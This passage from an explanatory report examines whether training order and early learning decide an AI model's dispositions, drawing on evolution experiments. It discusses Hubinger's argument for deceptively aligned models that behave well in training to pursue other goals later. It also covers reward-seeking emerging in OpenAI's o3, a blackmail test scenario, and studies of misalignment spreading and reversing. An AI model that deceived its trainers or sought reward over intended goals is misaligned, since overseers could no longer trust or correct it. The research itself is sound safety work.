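These language models were not identical to ordinary ones before the update, so a thorough enough test might have distinguished them. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that normal training produces such extreme fragility, but they think milder versions may occur naturally, such as misalignment that appears after many harmless updates. GPT-3.5 Turbo's loss of refusals after training on ordinary instructions fits that description, although Springer and colleagues' theory of curved training paths might explain the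 loss without any unusual hidden weakness.

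## Does the order of training change where a model ends up?

Both the order of training and the random details of a run can affect where a model ends up. Repeated runs usually reach almost the same training score, but the resulting models may behave differently in situations the training did not cover. How much this matters for alignment depends on whether these differences last.

### Chance, history and slow learning

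A process is *path-dependent* if its end state depends on the order and details of what came before. Chance alone does not make a process path-dependent. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back. Each draw is random, but the share of red draws approaches one half, whatever the first few draws were. Now suppose the person also adds another ball of the colour just drawn. The share of red balls still settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. If the first ball is red, red ends up in the majority three times out of four. Later draws matter much less. When the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, drawing a red one raises the expected final share of red only from 50% to 50.5%.

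Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) point out in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that biologists use "contingency" for both unpredictability and dependence on history. Dependence on history can come from epistasis. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that without epistasis, later mutations would not depend on earlier ones.

Training steps can interact in the same way. Suppose a model takes one small step on dataset A and then one on dataset B, while a copy takes them in the opposite order. With g, H and α standing as before for the gradient, how it changes as the weights move, and the learning rate, the two copies end up apart by approximately

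α²(H<sub>B</sub>g<sub>A</sub> − H<sub>A</sub>g<sub>B</sub>).

The order makes no difference if neither step changes the gradient for the other. Otherwise the copies differ after two steps, and further training may widen the gap or close it. If the combined score has a single peak, enough training on both datasets will bring both copies to that peak.

Slow learning can therefore look like path dependence. The best-known example is *grokking*, in which a network fits its training examples early but answers new ones correctly only much later. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) derived the length of this delay for a simple model and separated the effects of several factors, including the starting weights, the amount of data and *weight decay*, a steady pull on the weights towards zero. In experiments for *Same features, different encodings*, Manning-Coe,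 Gliozzi and Stapleton found that the weights typically shrink exponentially during the delay.

For example, suppose a network will generalise once its weights shrink to an eighth of their starting size, and each pass through the data shrinks them by 0.01%. It will generalise after about 20,800 passes. A researcher who stopped after 10,000 and compared this network with one that started with smaller weights would wrongly conclude that the starting weights had decided the outcome. A network can also keep learning while its test score is flat. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) found that a network's internal representations kept improving throughout the delay before it generalised.

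### Replaying evolution from the freezer

In 1988 Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of *E. coli* from a single clone. The bacteria live on glucose in a liquid that also contains citrate, at about 12 times the glucose concentration. *E. coli* normally cannot take in citrate when oxygen is present. Every day the researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid, and every 500 generations they freeze samples that they can revive later.

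After about 31,500 generations, one population began to grow on citrate. None of the other 11 had done so by generation 65,000. The change may have required one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time in any population, or it may have required earlier mutations that only this population had.

In *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, Blount (2011) tested these explanations by reviving bacteria from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. None of 8.4 trillion ancestral cells gained the ability, nor did any of 9 trillion cells from clones sampled in the first 15,000 generations. Later clones were significantly more likely to gain it. Blount and colleagues describe replays in which the ability evolved again only in populations founded with bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. Earlier mutations had evidently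 made the change possible, although it remained very rare.

As these earlier changes accumulated, the benefit of using citrate fell and then rose again. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) investigated why the ability took so long to evolve. According to Blount and colleagues, the study found that citrate use would have been slightly beneficial even in the ancestor. But mutations that greatly improved growth on glucose spread first, and they made citrate use harmful. Further mutations then made it slightly beneficial again. These reversals, which took thousands of generations, are an example of sign epistasis. By then, large improvements in glucose use had stopped sweeping through the population, so the first weak citrate users survived long enough to improve.

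Most of the other changes in Lenski's experiment depended much less on history. All 12 populations evolved faster growth and larger cells, often through mutations in the same genes. When researchers moved bacteria from each population to maltose, a different sugar, their fitness varied greatly at first but converged within 1,000 generations. But selection made the populations alike mainly in the conditions where it acted, so those that do about equally well on glucose can still differ considerably on other foods.

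### Two routes to a deceptive model

Evan Hubinger, who later led the work on sleeper agents, applied the idea of path dependence to alignment in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* A *deceptively aligned* model behaves well in training because this helps it pursue some other goal later. A truly aligned model would behave the same way in training and get the same score, so something other than the score must determine which of them emerges. Hubinger considered two possibilities.

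If path dependence is high, we need to follow how a model develops step by step. It first picks up rough goals that usually coincide with the intended one. For instance, in a video game where the coin is always at the right-hand edge, an agent may learn to go right rather than to get the coin. If training is varied enough, these goals could become accurate before the model understands that it is being trained, and it would then have no reason to deceive anyone. Hubinger thought this unlikely, because perfecting a goal brings diminishing returns while learning about the world helps with almost every task.

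Once the model understands its training, a small change that turns its rough goals into long-term ones can immediately raise its score, because its best strategy is then to do what the trainers want for now. From then on, the goal no longer affects the score, so the model is at a misaligned optimum on a plateau.

If path dependence is low, training reaches much the same solution by any route, so the outcome depends on which solutions training generally favours. Hubinger expected it to favour simple ones. An aligned model has to represent the developers' goal accurately, whereas a deceptive one can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one. Deception takes extra computation, but he doubted this would be enough to prevent it.

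Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, give a formula for the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. It comes from Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to whole regions of weight settings. After n training examples, the log-odds of a simple misaligned solution over a complex aligned one are approximately

C log n − nL,

where C is the difference in complexity and L is how much worse the simple solution fits the data. If C is 5 and L is 0.001, the misaligned solution remains more probable until n reaches about 54,500. If both fit equally well, the simpler one is favoured however much data there is. Gradient descent does not choose solutions exactly as this formula does, but experiments that Hubinger cites found the two fairly similar.

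He concluded that deception was the likely default in either case, and thought low path dependence slightly more likely. His forecast rests on strong assumptions. He assumed that training is demanding enough for the model to understand fully what the developers want, and he compared only one plausible path to each kind of model. The large number of possible deceptive goals also matters only if training is roughly as likely to produce one as another.

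The distinction between high and low path dependence is useful even if the forecast is wrong. If path dependence is high, a safety check halfway through training remains informative later, and a small early intervention can have a large effect. But two companies that follow nearly the same training recipe may produce models with different dispositions. If path dependence is low, similar recipes produce similar models, so earlier runs are a good guide to later ones. But a reassuring check halfway through is less informative, because later training may replace the dispositions the model had at that point.

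One objection at the time was that path dependence would come mainly from models whose behaviour affects their own training data. This can happen in reward-based fine-tuning, where an early habit can produce more of the data that strengthens it, whereas supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset uses the same data however the model behaves. The objection fits Hubinger's observation that repeated reinforcement-learning runs with the same set-up sometimes succeed and sometimes learn almost nothing. If it is right, path dependence varies between training methods, and developers can partly control it.

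### What changes with the random seed

A *random seed* is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing only the seed is the simplest way to test how much these choices affect the result.

By some measures, random seeds matter little. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found that training was highly consistent apart from a few outliers. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found very similar large-scale internal structure across four seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) tracked models' word predictions during training. Models with different seeds first became more alike, then moved sharply apart, and then began to converge again. Larger models converged again faster, while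 the smallest never did. Some differences between seeds may therefore disappear with more training or a larger model.

Models with similar average scores can still differ greatly in particular behaviours. In 2020 Tom McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test questions, but on questions where the subject and object had swapped places, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The copies shared the same pretraining and fine-tuning data, so the differences came from random details of the fine-tuning.

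Pretraining can also have effects that last through safety training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared the refusal patterns of pairs of safety-trained models. The average correlation was 0.984 when both models shared a pretraining run, 0.811 when they came from separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 when the data also differed.

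These experiments show that similar scores are only weak evidence that two models have similar dispositions, though none shows that the random seed can determine whether a model becomes deceptive.

Networks can also differ internally. *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi et al., 2025) trained networks on the same data by two routes. One task was to classify grids of tiny magnets as ordered or disordered, and the other was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Networks with small starting weights improved steadily on both the training examples and new ones, while those with larger starting weights went through grokking.

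Both routes led to the same solutions. In the magnet task, the networks measured the grid's energy, which depends on how many neighbouring magnets point in opposite directions. In the addition task, they represented numbers as combinations of waves. But some of the steadily trained addition networks stored their solution much more compactly. At one setting, the researchers could remove 95% of the weights with a 5% loss of accuracy, about five times the compression they achieved in networks that had grokked.

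This advantage disappeared with larger batches of examples, and the researchers found no such pattern in the magnet task. Still, the result shows that a network can keep traces of how it was trained even when it has learned the same solution as a network trained differently. These traces would matter for alignment if they changed how the model responded to its next round of training.

### When a model picks up its values

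Language models go through several stages of training, so researchers can also ask which stage sets their values. In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues tracked the opinions of four Llama and Qwen models during supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion and immigration, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the answers were supportive, neutral or opposed.

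Models' opinions changed quickly during supervised fine-tuning. When a Llama model with 3 billion weights trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its average probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first 9% of training. Another dataset, Alpaca, made the same model more supportive of immigration. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so these changes in opinion were a side effect.

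Preference training with popular datasets changed opinions less. Bhatia and colleagues suggest this is because the preferred and rejected answers usually differ in style but rarely in the values they express. To test this, they generated supportive and opposed answers to 9,453 prompts and trained models to prefer one kind. The table shows the change in the probability of a supportive answer about immigration. PPO is a common reward-based fine-tuning method, and SimPO is a preference optimisation method that uses no reference model.

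| Method | Popular preference data | Data that favour supportive answers |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| Direct preference optimisation | +0.02 | +0.53 |
| SimPO | +0.18 | +0.15 |

Only direct preference optimisation clearly responded to the stronger contrast. It was less effective in the other direction, moving the model only partway towards opposition, which had been rare after supervised fine-tuning. PPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model probably limited its effect, because weakening the penalty allowed larger changes. With the popular data, SimPO raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27, which seems inconsistent with the researchers' description of "minimal to no" change.

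So early values can last because later training barely pushes against them, even if they would be easy to change. Bhatia and colleagues always did supervised fine-tuning first, so their experiments do not show the effect of reversing the order. Their results on opinions about immigration also may not apply to a disposition to deceive.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar pattern in much larger models. The researchers gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the released versions, which had also gone through later stages. The two versions did about equally well on tests of ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and cheating at programming. The researchers limit this conclusion to Gemini. But reward-seeking grew in OpenAI's o3 during reinforcement learning, so a late stage can change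 dispositions when the change earns a higher score.

Knowing which training stage produced a trait may not be enough to prevent it. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* reports that removing examples of the unwanted behaviour from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. The traits it examines include blackmail in a contrived test scenario and expressions of negative emotion.

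### What a bad start costs

If path dependence is strong, a model that starts out misaligned may stay that way under feedback that would have kept another model aligned. More of the same feedback may then achieve little, and developers might do better to return to a saved copy. That copy may have to come from well before the misalignment appeared, because earlier changes may already have made it likely, as earlier mutations did with citrate use. Early inspection would also help. Hubinger recommends examining a model's goals before it can deceive, since punishing a deceptive model when it slips up may only make it more careful.

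If path dependence is weak, a bad start matters little and the score matters much more. With enough training, a good score could then align almost any model, provided that the score and the preference for simple solutions favour alignment. But a good start would give no lasting protection against a bad score. Going back to an earlier copy of the model would only delay the same result unless developers also changed the training.

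The evidence suggests that some traits depend on history more than others. History seems to matter most for behaviour that selection or training does not directly target, such as how bacteria raised on glucose grow on other foods or how BERT handles unusual sentences. Developers could reduce the influence of history by scoring models in a wider range of situations. Citrate use shows the limits of that approach. The ability was highly beneficial once the bacteria had refined it, but 11 of the 12 populations never acquired it because selection for growth on glucose did not reliably produce the mutations that had to come first. The same problem arises in training when the intermediate steps towards alignment earn no reward.

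## Do early-learned dispositions become harder to change?

An early change becomes harder to undo if later changes depend on it. Biologists call this *entrenchment* and have measured it in viruses and enzymes. In language models, tendencies from pretraining often survive fine-tuning, but they seem to do so mainly where fine-tuning does little to oppose them. The test that comes closest to measuring entrenchment in a model's dispositions found none, although it covered only short periods of training.

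### The growing cost of going back

To measure entrenchment, we can take a genotype at some time t, undo one earlier mutation and leave everything else as it is. The cost of undoing the mutation is

c(t) = f(present genotype) − f(present genotype without the mutation),

where f is fitness. The mutation is entrenched if this cost rises as later mutations accumulate. A high cost at a single time proves nothing, because the mutation may have been just as costly to undo when it first appeared.

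Suppose the original genotype has a fitness of 10 and mutation A adds 1. Mutation B adds 1 with A and subtracts 1 without it. Mutation C adds 1 with A and subtracts 2 without it.

| Mutations present | Fitness | Fitness if A is undone | Cost of undoing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| A and B | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| A, B and C | 13 | 7 | 6 |

Now suppose the environment changes and every genotype with A loses 4 points. A population that has only A drops to 7 and can return to 10 by losing A. A population with all three mutations drops to 9, and losing any one of them would lower its fitness further, to 7 or 8, so it is on a local peak lower than the original genotype. Similarly, a misaligned disposition could become a misaligned optimum if a model later learned useful skills that worked only in combination with it.

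Later changes can also make an early one easier to undo. *Senescence and entrenchment in evolution of amino acid sites* (2020) calls this *senescence* and explains that it should happen when the preferences at a position in a protein shift independently of the amino acid already there. Evolving species then lose that amino acid faster as time passes, whereas they lose an entrenched one more slowly.

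### A flu mutation that the virus can no longer undo

Influenza viruses enter human cells using a surface protein called hemagglutinin, the main target of our antibodies. In H3N2, a seasonal flu virus, a mutation at hemagglutinin position 195 appeared in 2020 and then became dominant. Yu, Kikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Pleiotropic mutational effects on function and stability constrain the antigenic evolution*, tested what would happen if a 2022 strain lost this mutation. They built harmless viruses that can enter a cell only once and that together carried about 99% of the protein's 9,576 possible single changes.

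Reversing the 2020 mutation made the virus far worse at entering cells. The mutation had allowed the virus to acquire two others, at positions 159 and 160, which help it escape antibodies but weaken the protein's binding to the cell if position 195 returns to its original amino acid. Reversal had therefore become very harmful to the virus within about two years. The researchers confirmed this result and three similar ones with a second type of weakened virus, in which each reversal reduced the amount of infectious virus more than a hundredfold.

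The same kind of interaction can also make a previously harmful mutation tolerable. A mutation at position 140, which helps the virus escape some people's antibodies, spread only in 2022. It would have reduced the amount of infectious virus nearly fortyfold in a strain from 2009, but it makes little difference in the 2022 strain.

Entrenchment was common only in the pocket of the protein that binds to the cell. Elsewhere, the virus tolerated nearly every reversal, and reversals almost never reduced the protein's stability in acid, which also matters for infection. Haddox, Dingens and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping mutational effects along the evolutionary landscape of HIV envelope*, found a similar pattern when they compared two versions of HIV's entry protein that differ at more than 100 positions. The preferred amino acids clearly differed at only 30 of the more than 600 positions they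 tested. The age of a change is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to undo, and it matters more whether anything important has come to depend on the change.

### An enzyme that returned by another route

A population may recover what it lost even if it can't undo its early mutations. Kaltenbach, Jackson and colleagues (2015), in *Reverse evolution leads to genotypic incompatibility despite functional and active site convergence*, showed this by evolving an enzyme towards a new function and then back. The original enzyme breaks down paraoxon, a toxic compound related to nerve agents. In each round, the researchers introduced random mutations into the enzyme's gene, put the mutated genes into bacteria and screened 2,000 to 10,000 colonies for the activity they wanted. They started the next round from the best variant or a mixture of several good ones.

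After 22 rounds and 26 mutations, the enzyme was about 100,000 times better at breaking down a different class of compound and about 100,000 times worse at its original reaction. Most of this loss was a side effect, because the researchers selected against that reaction only in the last four rounds.

They then selected for the old activity again. Within 12 rounds, that activity had risen more than 10,000-fold and matched the original enzyme's. But only 5 of the 26 mutations had reverted, and 9 new ones had appeared, 2 of them at positions that had already changed. The final enzyme differed from the original at 28 positions, up from 26.

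The enzyme's active site, where the reaction takes place, did return almost to its original shape, though through different mutations. The two zinc ions there were 3.8 ångströms apart in the original enzyme, 3.3 in the evolved one and 3.8 again at the end.

Epistasis explains why so few mutations reverted. The first mutation, at position 254, had reduced the old activity, so undoing it immediately would have helped. By the end of the 22 rounds, undoing it cut the old activity at least tenfold. Other mutations became easier to undo, and ten reversals would have helped at the start of the return. Nine of them had lost their benefit by the end because new mutations had made them unnecessary. For example, an early mutation at position 306 had left the active site too roomy for paraoxon. After a new mutation at position 308 compensated for this, reversing the mutation at 306 made the enzyme worse.

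To see how far apart the original and final enzymes were, the researchers swapped their amino acids one at a time at all 28 positions where they differed. The two enzymes do the same job equally well, but only eight of the swaps were harmless in both. Another 15 harmed one enzyme, and five harmed both. The enzymes may be on separate peaks, or a longer neutral path may still connect them.

Some reversals were apparently necessary. When the researchers repeated the selection for the old activity but discarded every variant with a reverted mutation, that activity rose only about 70-fold in five rounds and then stopped rising, at a level about 340 times lower than in the main experiment. Because they always chose the best variant, they might have missed a path that led further through neutral mutations or slightly weaker variants.

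The experiment followed only these two reversals, and the bacteria made extra helper proteins that kept unstable variants working. Kaltenbach and colleagues also acknowledge that an enzyme that had evolved further might never have recovered its old function.

This is partly encouraging for a misaligned model, because training may restore aligned behaviour even if it cannot undo the changes that caused the misalignment. But the final enzyme kept about a fifth of the activity it had gained in the first 22 rounds, and the researchers suspect that removing the rest would have required selecting against it. A realigned model might similarly keep much of its capacity for misaligned behaviour unless the new training specifically discourages it.

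### Does entrenchment need selection?

The flu virus and the enzyme were both adapting to strong selection. It is less clear whether changes also become entrenched when a protein drifts neutrally. Earlier computer simulations suggested that they do, but *Epistasis plays a limited role in driving entrenchment during neutral protein evolution* (Schmelkin, Chung and colleagues, 2026) argues that those simulations were not really neutral.

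The simulations used a statistical model of which amino acids tend to occur together, fitted to a large family of related proteins. For one family, the data included more than 26,000 sequences from proteins with very different functions, such as detecting light and responding to hormones. A simulated protein could therefore drift towards a different function without its modelled fitness falling.

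Schmelkin and colleagues used the same model to give each sequence an energy score. For the same protein in different vertebrates, the score stays within a narrow range, from 400 to 416 for one hormone receptor. In the older simulations, the score could leave that range after as few as three changes. The researchers reran those simulations but rejected any change that took the score outside the range. Undoing an early change then altered the score very little, by 1.36 on average in one protein, and was about as likely to raise it as to lower it. Across the family, about 98% of reversals stayed within the normal range.

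They conclude that strong entrenchment in nature probably points to a history of adaptation or some other non-neutral process. This conclusion depends on how well the energy score represents fitness. Their filter also admits only changes with small effects, by design, which makes it harder for strong dependence to develop. *Evolution of Amino Acid Propensities under Stability-Mediated Epistasis* (2022) offers some support from a different kind of model, in which natural selection acts only to keep proteins stable. It found that later stabilising changes make a protein more tolerant of replacing an existing amino acid, while destabilising changes make it less tolerant. The two kinds should be equally common in the long run.

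If training works similarly, a disposition that doesn't affect the score should not become much harder to change just because time passes. A disposition that helps the model score well while it learns other things, such as the reward-seeking in o3, would be more likely to become harder to change.

### What longer training does to skills

Machine-learning researchers have known for years that early training can have lasting effects, but most of their evidence concerns skills. In 2017 Alessandro Achille and colleagues trained image classifiers on blurred pictures and then on sharp ones. The networks recovered if the switch came early, but if it came too late they stayed less accurate even after much more training on sharp pictures. The researchers called the early phase a *critical learning period*, after the period in childhood when an untreated cataract can permanently damage sight. Early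 training on upside-down pictures had no lasting effect.

In 2022 Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues described a *primacy bias* in reinforcement learning. Agents that trained too heavily on their first experiences later couldn't learn properly from better ones. Periodically resetting the last layers of the network, while keeping the stored experiences, largely solved the problem.

Networks can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image-recognition tasks, one after another. In one set-up, accuracy on a new task fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th task. Loss of plasticity differs from entrenchment, which is about how hard it is to undo one particular change. A network that has lost plasticity would have trouble learning both good and bad dispositions.

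Language models can show a related problem, in which longer pretraining leads to worse performance after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The model kept improving during pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion *tokens* (words or word fragments) scored up to 3% lower on instruction-following than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The researchers did not see this decline in a version with 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

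The models had not become rigid. Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models from scratch and added the same amount of random noise to their weights at different stages of training. The longer a model had trained, the more of its earlier learning the noise destroyed. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate also destroyed more in models that had trained longer. Developers can protect earlier learning by changing the weights less, but the model may then learn less from fine-tuning.

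This resembles entrenchment in one respect, because moving a model's weights by a given amount harms its performance more the longer it has been trained. If the same is true of alignment training, realigning a long-trained model could make it lose more of its abilities. But the researchers measured language prediction and general skills, and did not try to reverse a disposition.

Other aspects of training matter besides its length. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that models pretrained with stronger weight decay gained more from later fine-tuning. Some models that were worse at the end of pretraining overtook better ones after fine-tuning. This result also concerns skills rather than dispositions.

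### Do models spring back to their pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) present the best-known evidence about dispositions in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that models are *elastic*, meaning further training tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples (positive film reviews or safe answers), then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones (negative reviews or unsafe answers). Models given more good examples were better before the training on bad examples but deteriorated faster during it, and the decline then levelled off. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more data.

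A tendency to revert towards pretrained behaviour would explain this pattern, but so would simpler causes. A model that starts with better behaviour has more room to get worse, and a larger model may learn more quickly from any examples, including bad ones.

A second experiment compared training forwards and backwards. The researchers saved three versions of each model during a single round of fine-tuning. They then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones (forwards) and later versions on answers from earlier ones (backwards). The training loss was lower for backward training in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The researchers take this as evidence that going back is easier. But the two directions used different answers, and the earlier versions' answers may have been easier to predict.

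Ji and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a small amount of new training worsens a model's fit to each earlier dataset roughly in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data would worsen about 10,000 times as fast. The proof treats the model as if it had learned from all the data together, so the order of training doesn't affect the result. If this theory is right, pretraining has a strong influence because there is so much of it, not because it came first.

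### The closest test of entrenchment

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, varied how long they trained a model on one disposition before trying to reverse it. They used Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 8 billion weights. In one set of experiments, they trained models to give safe answers and then unsafe ones. In another, they made models broadly misaligned and then trained them on harmless answers. If the first disposition had become entrenched, models trained on it for longer should have taken longer to change.

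Both the aligned and the misaligned models returned quickly to their starting behaviour, however long the first stage had lasted. This fits the fast recoveries in other realignment experiments. But the first stage was only a short period of supervised fine-tuning on one kind of data. The flu mutation became entrenched because other useful changes came to depend on it, whereas these models had no chance to learn useful skills that depended on the new disposition.

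The researchers explain the quick return with a formula for how supervised fine-tuning changes the probability of an aligned answer. In a simplified case where the model chooses among single-word answers, and training on one answer does not directly affect the others, the change in that probability, a, after one step is approximately

αa(1 − a)[M − aN₊ + (1 − a)N₋],

where α is the learning rate. M measures how much better the training data match the model's usual good answers than its usual bad ones. N₊ and N₋ measure how narrow the model's range of good and bad answers is. Each is the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers of that kind.

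If a model has two equally likely good answers to a prompt, N₊ is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If it has ten, N₊ is 0.1. If 90% of the model's answers are good, N₋ is 0.1, and the new data are unrelated to alignment (so M is zero), then the bracket is −0.44 for the model with two good answers and −0.08 for the one with ten. The narrower model therefore loses its alignment more than five times as fast. A mostly misaligned model is pulled toward alignment in a similar way. The strength of the pull depends on how the model answers now, regardless of its age.

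In experiments with four safety datasets, models trained on narrower data lost their safety faster, even when the later training used ordinary instructions. This is consistent with the theory, although Huang and colleagues could not directly measure the terms of their formula in full-sized models.

The first stage still affected later training. When the researchers trained the models on the original data again in a third stage, those that had spent longer on it in the first stage relearned it faster, even though all of them started the third stage with similar scores. A few steps of bad data could bring broad misalignment back after a repair. This may not happen with every method. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, which used preference optimisation, a Llama model became harder to change in either direction over five rounds.

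### When stories about AI shape a model

Another way to test early influences is to change a model's pretraining data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, to ordinary text. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

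The researchers tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The researchers had written the synthetic documents to match the scenarios based on articles, but not those based on a textbook. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

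| Pretraining data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI still had an advantage afterwards. When the prompt asked for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, it chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

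The effect of stories about misaligned AI did not last in the same way. After fine-tuning, the model trained on extra stories of this kind was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that more exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train out. Some ways of adding these stories later in training did have a lasting effect.

Good documents did not have to come early either. Models trained on them throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time after fine-tuning. Models trained on only a tenth as much of this text, all in the final 1% of pretraining, did so 15.2% of the time. If dispositions learned early were especially hard to change, we would expect a larger difference.

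The researchers also tested for the elastic return that Ji and colleagues describe. They fine-tuned their finished models on about 730 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, and saw no drift back towards the behaviour of the pretrained models. This was a fairly weak test because much of the material resembled the models' earlier training data, but it shows that models do not always revert when training continues.

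An early good disposition did not reliably protect a model against training that opposed it. All four models became broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The rates varied, but no version was consistently more resistant. The good disposition had lasted through the earlier fine-tuning, but that training hardly opposed it, because its safety examples dealt mostly with misuse by people, while the scenarios tested deception and power-seeking by the AI.

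These results come from one run of each model and from multiple-choice tests. The fine-tuning also left out reinforcement learning, which might have changed the models more.

### Early is not always strongest

Other experiments on the timing of pretraining data give mixed results. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tested how well models stayed safe after harmless fine-tuning on mathematics. With ordinary sampling of answers, the safest models were first trained on safety data after about 20% of pretraining, but with SafeBeam, a different method of choosing answers, the safest were trained on it from the start.

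*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compared models pretrained on a steady mix of aligned and misaligned examples with models whose share of misaligned examples rose during pretraining. After the same fine-tuning on aligned examples, both kinds wrote well-aligned text. But when the researchers measured output probabilities directly, the models pretrained on the steady mix gave higher probability to misaligned continuations. The difference barely showed in the fine-tuning loss, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed it.

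A disposition from pretraining may also affect how far later misalignment spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* used an artificial dataset to vary how much of an unwanted behaviour a small model saw in pretraining. The researchers then trained the model to behave well, and later retrained it to misbehave on one narrow task. The more of the unwanted behaviour the model had seen in pretraining, the more the misbehaviour spread to other tasks. Its strength on those tasks rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 of its strength on the narrow task. Tice and colleagues found no consistent effect like this, perhaps because their synthetic documents made up only about 1% of the pretraining data.

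### How to measure entrenchment in a model

None of these experiments measured how much removing a disposition lowers the training score at successive points in a long training run. Researchers could test this by saving copies of a model during training, weakening the same disposition by the same amount in each, and recording how far the score falls. Anthropic made one measurement of this kind when it found that suppressing Claude Fable 5's representation of its grader lowered its reward. If reward-seeking were becoming entrenched, the drop should be larger in later copies.

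The results of Springer and colleagues suggest a necessary control. Longer-trained models may lose more from any change to their weights, so researchers should also make random changes of the same size to each copy. To suggest that the model's other abilities had come to depend on that particular disposition, the damage from changing it would have to grow faster with training than the damage from random changes.

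## What can help when ordinary fine-tuning stalls?

The right remedy depends on why training has stalled. Evolving populations can cross fitness valleys in several ways, and most have a rough counterpart in training, but there is little evidence that these counterparts realign models. There is more evidence for changing the data or the score used in training. When developers can't trust their tests to find leftover misalignment, going back to an earlier copy of the model is usually safer than repairing the current one.

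### How populations leave a peak

A harmful mutation can sometimes spread through a whole population by luck, which biologists call genetic drift. Suppose a mutation lowers fitness by a small fraction c. By a standard formula that Servajean and Bitbol (2022) use in *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes*, the chance that one mutant's descendants take over a population of N individuals is approximately

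(e<sup>2c</sup> − 1) / (e<sup>2Nc</sup> − 1).

A new mutation that lowers fitness by 1% has about a 1 in 300 chance of spreading to every member of a population of 100, but about a 1 in 24 billion chance in a population of 1,000.

Larger populations can cross the valley another way. The harmful mutation stays rare, but one of its carriers acquires the second mutation before its line dies out, and the double mutant then spreads. Biologists call this *stochastic tunnelling*, because most of the population never enters the valley. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (2014) gives a formula for the population size at which tunnelling becomes the more likely route. If the harmful mutation reduces fitness by 1% and each carrier has a 1 in 100,000 chance of founding a successful line of double mutants, that size is about 380 individuals.

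Splitting a population into groups that rarely mix can also help it cross a fitness valley. According to *Quantifying the role of population subdivision in evolution on rugged fitness landscapes* (2013), each group then tries to cross almost independently, so in the best case the crossing takes only as long as it takes the fastest group.

A larger population does not always do better. Servajean and Bitbol found that average fitness rises with population size in the very long run, but a large population may take extremely long to cross a valley. They also found that the average height of the first peak a population reaches rose steadily with population size in only about 40% of small random landscapes with more than one peak. In around 30% of these landscapes, it was greatest at an intermediate size.

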